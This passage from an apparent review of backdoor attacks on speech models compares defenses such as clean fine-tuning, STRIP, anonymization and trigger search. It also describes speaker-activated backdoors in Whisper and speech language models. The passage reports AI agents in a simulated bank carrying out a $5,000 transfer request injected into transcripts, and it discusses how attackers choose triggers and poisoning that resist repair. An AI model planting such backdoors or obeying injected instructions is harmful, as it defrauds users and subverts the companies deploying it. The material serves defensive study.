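| Audio | "Ultrasonic" tone | No | 87.71% / 91.96% | No result | 89.32% / 0.32% | 39.41% / 58.40% | 87.70% / 91.96% | Not run |
| Images | Fixed patch | No | 77.10% / 94.86% | 54.11% / 0% | 78.35% / 3.49% | 70.16% / 2.37% | 39.55% / 13.37% | 48.91% / 0.06% |
| Images | Reduced color detail | Yes | 77.30% / 83.22% | 24.68% / 0% | 78.68% / 7.02% | 67.51% / 12.08% | 60.37% / 42.92% | No result |
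| Images | Separate pattern for each picture | Yes | 77.90% / 99.92% | 58.85% / 0.01% | 79.27% / 2.68% | 27.14% / 41.08% | 76.74% / 2.50% | 48.12% / 6.46% |
| Images | Slight warping | Yes | 77.96% / 99.37% | 26.53% / 1.68% | 78.33% / 9.00% | 70.61% / 1.99% | 23.05% / 23.17% | 50.52% / 1.89% |

Yu and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on audio, because their version accepts only certain input sizes, but they expected it to work as well on other kinds of data as on images. The tests on DriNet's generated patterns and on the phase filter give little support for that expectation.

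The paper classifies none of its four audio triggers as sample-specific, but the guitar-effects trigger alters each recording differently, so only that trigger tests whether a defense can handle variation.

Clean fine-tuning did best by far, removing three of the four audio backdoors and slightly raising benign accuracy. But a model can still misrecognize recordings that contain the trigger, even when the attack success rate is low. After fine-tuning, the model recognized the right word in 84.58% of recordings with the blended sound, but in only 16.88% of those with guitar effects and 7.72% of those with DABA's sounds. Part of the reason may be that the guitar effects and DABA's sounds make speech hard for any model to recognize. Running the same recordings through a clean model would test this.

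CLP's results on audio are within a hundredth of a point of the results with no defense. CLP probably removed almost nothing, so the test is weak evidence of whether the backdoors could resist it.

The detectors also did suspiciously badly. Activation clustering flagged about 32% of poisoned recordings and, judging by its overall accuracy, about 32% of clean ones. It also did no better than guessing on images, although it had been nearly perfect in its original image test. On the fixed ultrasonic tone, STRIP flagged about 62% of both poisoned and clean recordings.

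Yu and colleagues repeated the tests after adding random noise to a quarter of the data. STRIP then detected 84.5% of the recordings with the ultrasonic tone, with false alarms on about 5% of clean ones. For the other three audio triggers, it stayed close to guessing. With noise, fine-tuning reduced DABA's attack success to 2.05%, compared with 31.44% without it, but fine-pruning left guitar effects working 49.22% of the time, up from 5.24%. Yu and colleagues conclude that noise helps defenses, but their statistical test found no significant difference in detection accuracy for noisy data (p = 0.197). Only wrong labels gave a significant improvement (p = 0.012). These large changes in both directions may reflect differences between training runs.

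Newer comparisons have superseded much of the 2024 benchmark. STRIP separated fixed tones from clean speech almost perfectly in the 2026 STEP study, so its poor results in the benchmark probably come from the benchmark's settings. Clean fine-tuning has done worse in newer tests than in the benchmark, including those on the fixed triggers in the GN-FT study, the phase filter and the hidden sounds in *DRL-CLBA*.

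### Fine-tuning against converted voices

In *Fake the Real* (2023), Ye, Mao and colleagues used voice conversion as a sample-specific trigger. Software changed the voice in each poisoned recording to a chosen person's but kept the words. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked at least 99% of the time on two models that recognize spoken commands and two that recognize speakers.

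The researchers fine-tuned one command model and one speaker model, RawNet3, on clean data. Attack success fell by about half on the command model but hardly changed on the speaker model, even after 20 epochs. The researchers suggest that a speaker model links a false identity to the target label especially firmly. A related explanation is that clean command data contains many voices saying the same word, so the command model learns to ignore the voice, while a speaker model still needs it to identify the speaker.

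The trigger also varied less than the term "sample-specific" suggests. Conversions based on a different sentence from the same person still activated the backdoor 92% to 99.8% of the time, while conversions to other voices did so at most 12% of the time. The person's real speech never activated it. The model had apparently learned the sound of one artificial voice, which is fairly constant across recordings.

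Ye, Mao and colleagues also trained models with a fixed trigger but didn't report fine-tuning them, so it's unclear how much of the resistance came from voice conversion. GN-FT's results on VSVC suggest that backdoors triggered by converted voices can be removed, at least from command models. Nobody appears to have tried GN-FT on a speaker model.

### How much clean data the defender has

Some of these disagreements may come from the clean data. The table shows results for fine-tuning without pruning or a gradient penalty.

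| Study | Clean data | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg | Held-out recordings, amount not given | Digits: 77% to 43.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5% of the clean training data | Commands: fixed triggers stayed at 99–100%; guitar effects fell from 97% to 72% |
| Yu and colleagues | Clean data, amount not given | Commands: 92–96% to between 0.3% and 31% |
| Ye, Mao and colleagues | Clean data, amount not given | Commands: roughly halved; speakers: little change |

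The results conflict most on the ultrasonic tone. Fine-tuning left this backdoor intact in one study and removed it in another, although both used Speech Commands. Yu and colleagues may have had more clean data, since fine-tuning raised benign accuracy above its starting level in their test, while ordinary fine-tuning with 5% of the data lowered it slightly in the GN-FT study. This explanation is a guess, because the networks and learning rates may also have differed.

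Within a single study, the effect of more data is easier to see. Zhou and colleagues varied the amount for GN-FT on ResNet.

| Share of clean training data | Audio BadNets: attack success | "Ultrasonic" tone: attack success | Guitar effects: attack success | Guitar effects: benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.00% | 5.86% | 11.66% | 85.51% |
| 5% | 2.92% | 0.21% | 15.99% | 89.98% |
| 10% | 3.54% | 1.04% | 5.26% | 92.87% |
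| 20% | 3.31% | 2.47% | 3.64% | 94.75% |
| 40% | 2.88% | 0.76% | 2.66% | 95.64% |

With 20% or more of the training set available as clean data, the guitar effects were about as easy to remove as the fixed triggers. If the training set had 30,000 one-second clips, 5% would be 25 minutes of speech and 40% would be 200 minutes. Someone with that much clean, labeled speech might prefer to train a new model.

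Large models need far more speech and training to repair. The backdoor in HuBERT survived ordinary fine-tuning on 10 hours of transcribed speech. The researchers then trained for more than three times as many steps, with more data in each, which took about 12.8 times as long. With at least 80 hours of speech, this brought the word error rate on audio containing the siren below 20%. An attacker could make the repair harder by doubling the speech used to plant the backdoor, from about 100 to 200 hours. This preserved more of the backdoor's effect when the defender had 60 hours of speech or less, but made little difference beyond that.

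The clean recordings can come from a different dataset than the one the attacker poisoned. Krčo and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor in the speech recognizer Whisper by fine-tuning it on unrelated recordings that included no speech from the person whose voice was the trigger.

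## Speaker-activated backdoors in Whisper and a speech language model

Most of the models discussed so far pick one answer from a list of words or speakers. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues attacked models that write free text, using one person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker doesn't alter the recording, and the person can say anything, so no two triggered recordings are alike.

### What the backdoor does

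The study covers two speech recognizers, Whisper and Parakeet, and speech language models from the Qwen and Voxtral families. Speech recognizers turn a recording into a transcript, which a company may then pass to another program. Developers usually build speech language models by connecting an audio encoder to a language model, according to *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025). These models can transcribe speech or answer a spoken question directly, without producing a transcript that someone could check.

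In the main experiment, the backdoored model outputs "I am hacked" when the target speaks and transcribes everyone else normally. The attack success rate is the share of the target's clips that produce this phrase, and the false-activation rate is the share of other people's clips that do. The targets were five actors with interviews in the VoxCeleb2 collection: Judi Dench, Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling.

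| Model | Kind | Attack success, Dench | Attack success, average of other four | False activation, average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | Recognizer | Not reported | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium | Recognizer | 90.2% | 59.8% | 0.2% |
| Whisper-large | Recognizer | 99.5% | 86.8% | 0.9% |
| Parakeet | Recognizer | 97.0% | 61.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Speech language model | 77.4% | 32.0% | 2.9% |
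| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Speech language model | 92.4% | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | Speech language model | Not reported | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | Speech language model | Not reported | 19.0% | 1.0% |

The study's main figures are for Dench, whom the researchers chose because the collection has plenty of her speech. In every model with results for all five speakers, the attack worked less well for each of the other four than for Dench.

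Speakers who sound similar to the target activate the backdoor more often than random strangers do. In Whisper-medium, the backdoor for Watts responded to 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers, and 10 of those speakers activated it at least once. The backdoors for Sheen almost never responded to anyone else.

Some of these models would fail an ordinary quality check. On FLEURS, a public test set not used in the attack, Whisper-medium with the Dench backdoor had a word error rate of 13.2%, about twice the original model's. The two smaller Qwen models output "I am hacked" for 26% and 19% of the FLEURS recordings, none of which came from the target speaker. Parakeet would be harder to catch because its word error rate rose by at most 1.6 percentage points on three test sets.

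Krčo and colleagues also tested two less obvious behaviors, both with Dench as the target. In one, Whisper-medium added or removed a "not" to reverse the meaning of what she said. This worked on 35% of suitable clips. In the other, the model ended her transcript with an added request to transfer $5,000. This worked on 93.2% of clips in Whisper-medium and 77.4% in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. The researchers then gave these transcripts to AI agents (GPT-4o and three Claude models) in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer 48% to 95% of the time, depending on the agent and the speech model.

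### Fine-tuning on clean speech

The researchers tested the defenses on two of the five targets, Patel and Watts, using the "I am hacked" behavior. For clean fine-tuning, they compared European Parliament speeches from VoxPopuli, VoxCeleb recordings that included the target's voice, and VoxCeleb recordings that did not. The table shows attack success.

| Model | Target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without target | VoxCeleb with target |
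|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium | Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning Whisper-medium on any one of the three datasets was enough to remove the backdoor. A company that fine-tunes Whisper on its own recordings might therefore remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there.

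Qwen was much harder to repair. VoxPopuli lowered its attack success only from about 46% to 32% on average, and the drop for Watts was small enough that it may be chance. Watts's attack success rate in Whisper-medium before any defense varies from 48.5% to 66.4% between the study's tables. VoxCeleb recordings without the target's voice practically removed Patel's backdoor, leaving a success rate of 2.8%, close to the 2.5% of strangers' clips that had activated it before the repair. Watts's backdoor disappeared only when the repair data included her voice.

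As with unlearning in Neural Cleanse, including the target's voice works because a correctly transcribed clip of Watts contradicts the attacker's rule. A defender doesn't know whose voice is the trigger, but could include recordings of the people an attacker is most likely to choose, such as the company's executives.

Krčo and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ, and two targets provide little evidence for an explanation. They also don't report how much clean speech they used or how well the repaired models transcribed. Qwen might need more speech and longer training, as HuBERT did.

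### Disguising the voice

Voice anonymization changes a recording so that the speaker is hard to recognize but the words remain clear. A service could apply it to every recording before transcription. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods described in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

The McAdams method moves the resonances that give a voice its character. In effect, it changes a resonance at frequency f to

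f′ = f₀(f / f₀)^α,

where f₀ is about 2,550 Hz and α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.9, chosen anew for each recording. If α is 0.8, a resonance at 500 Hz moves up to about 690 Hz and one at 4,000 Hz moves down to about 3,650 Hz. The speaker's rhythm and intonation stay the same.

ASR-BN (here ASR means automatic speech recognition) rebuilds the recording in another voice. It replaces the features that a speech recognizer computes for each moment with the nearest entries from a fixed set, which discards much of the information about the speaker. A synthesizer then combines these entries with the original pitch and a different person's voice. Keeping the pitch retains more information about the speaker than a transcript would, although Krčo and colleagues describe the method as transcribing the text and generating a new recording.

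The table gives the range of attack success for Patel and Watts, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for one the attacker had prepared for that anonymizer.

| Model | McAdams, ordinary backdoor | McAdams, prepared backdoor | ASR-BN, ordinary backdoor | ASR-BN, prepared backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 3.4–7.3% | 74.0–99.1% | 0% | 52.6–64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 9.6–12.9% | 90.4–97.4% | 0–0.6% | 84.2–90.5% |

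Both methods work well against an attacker who doesn't expect them and poorly against one who does. One likely reason is that anonymized speech still carries traces of the speaker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) reports how well a speaker-verification system trained on anonymized speech recognizes people. The equal error rate was 3.91% on original recordings, 4.71% after McAdams and 21.28% after ASR-BN, compared with 50% for guessing. McAdams therefore hides almost nothing about the speaker's identity from a system trained on its output.

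The prepared models may instead have learned to respond to the sound of the anonymizer rather than to the disguised voice. That would be less worrying, because they would then write "I am hacked" for everyone whose speech the service anonymized, and the service would soon notice. The false-activation rate for other people's anonymized speech would settle the question, but Krčo and colleagues don't report it. They also matched each backdoor to the anonymizer used in the test, while a real attacker would have to guess which one the service uses.

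Krčo and colleagues did not measure how much anonymization harms transcription, but Miao and colleagues did, using audiobook recordings and a recognizer other than Whisper. The word error rate rose from 1.84% to 9.96% with McAdams and to 4.44% with ASR-BN. McAdams therefore adds more errors than ASR-BN, and it also protects less. In a separate test with Whisper-large and three other anonymizers, the error rate on English rose from 6.28% to between 9.34% and 17.11%.

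Anonymization also makes the speaker's tone harder to recognize. A system that recognizes four emotions averaged 71% on the original recordings, 53% after McAdams and 38% after ASR-BN. This matters for a speech language model meant to respond to how someone sounds. Anonymization is also useless for protecting speaker identification, because it removes the voice characteristics the model has to recognize.

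Cruder changes to the sound gave erratic results. On Whisper-medium with Dench as the target, added noise lowered attack success from 90.2% to 81.4%, and reverberation lowered it to 83.5%. Keeping only telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 49 points over three training runs. Three percentages with that average can vary so much only if one is close to zero and another close to 100, so the telephone filter must have almost completely stopped one backdoor and barely affected another, although both had the same target and the same kind of model.

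### Why Neural Cleanse has no labels to compare

Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to search and compare, and a model that generates free text has no such list. The model selects each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 30,000 tokens, there are 900 million possible two-token outputs. Searching them all at the speed Neural Cleanse reached on face recognition would take more than 400 years.

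Smaller increases in the search space already make scanning too slow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes a contest to detect backdoors in models that locate objects in images. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was 10 minutes.

The comparison would still be flawed with faster computers. The anomaly index assumes that clean labels need changes of roughly similar size, but some phrases are much easier to produce than others. The backdoor that adds or removes "not" has no fixed phrase to search for, because its output depends on what the person said. The mask and pattern are also as unsuitable for a voice as for a guitar effect.

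### What a search could look for instead

Krčo and colleagues did not test any inversion methods, and no published work appears to have tried one on a speech model that outputs text. The closest evidence comes from text models.

A defender can search for the attacker's text instead of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe BAIT, which works because a backdoored language model has learned the attacker's text as a sequence, so each token strongly predicts the next. The defender tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to a set of clean prompts, and suspects a backdoor if one token leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. This takes about 30,000 starting points rather than 900 million. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for methods that searched for the trigger and the text together.

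For Whisper, the defender would play clean recordings, force each transcript to begin with "I", and see what follows. A clean model should continue with whatever the person said. A backdoored one might continue with "am hacked", but it might not, because a recognizer depends heavily on the audio and the attacker wants it to transcribe everyone else correctly. The method wouldn't suit the version of Parakeet in the study, which does not predict each token from the ones before it. It would also miss a backdoor that only inserts a "not".

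A second option is to define the unwanted behavior and search for whatever causes it. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) did this for text summarizers with a backdoor that makes summaries longer. The better of its two search methods recovered a three-token trigger in at least 24 of 30 runs for every model and dataset. In speech, the unwanted behavior could be a wrong transcript, and the defender could search for voices that cause it. The defender would use voice-conversion software to render clean recordings in one voice after another, moving toward voices that cause more errors.

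To make progress, such a search needs inputs that resemble the trigger to have some effect. The backdoor for Watts would help, since similar voices sometimes activated it, but the one for Sheen would give the search almost no guidance. An attacker can also choose a trigger so that fewer similar inputs have an effect. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, one backdoor needed a beep followed by a bark. That sequence raised the word error rate to 81.9%, but the rate stayed below 15% with either sound alone or with both in the wrong order.

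A company may be able to check likely victims, such as its executives, without a search. It can transcribe existing recordings of them and compare the transcripts with what they said.

Any search for a trigger will have to deal with false alarms. For a model that judges whether reviews are positive, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes words like "magnificent" from the search because they push any such model toward "positive". The equivalent in speech is a recording of someone saying "I am hacked", which should make any good recognizer write those words. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a stranger case, a single short sound that makes a clean Whisper model end its transcript before writing a word when played before any speech. A defender who found such a sound in a suspect model would have to look for one in a clean copy of Whisper too before concluding that the suspect model had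 a backdoor.
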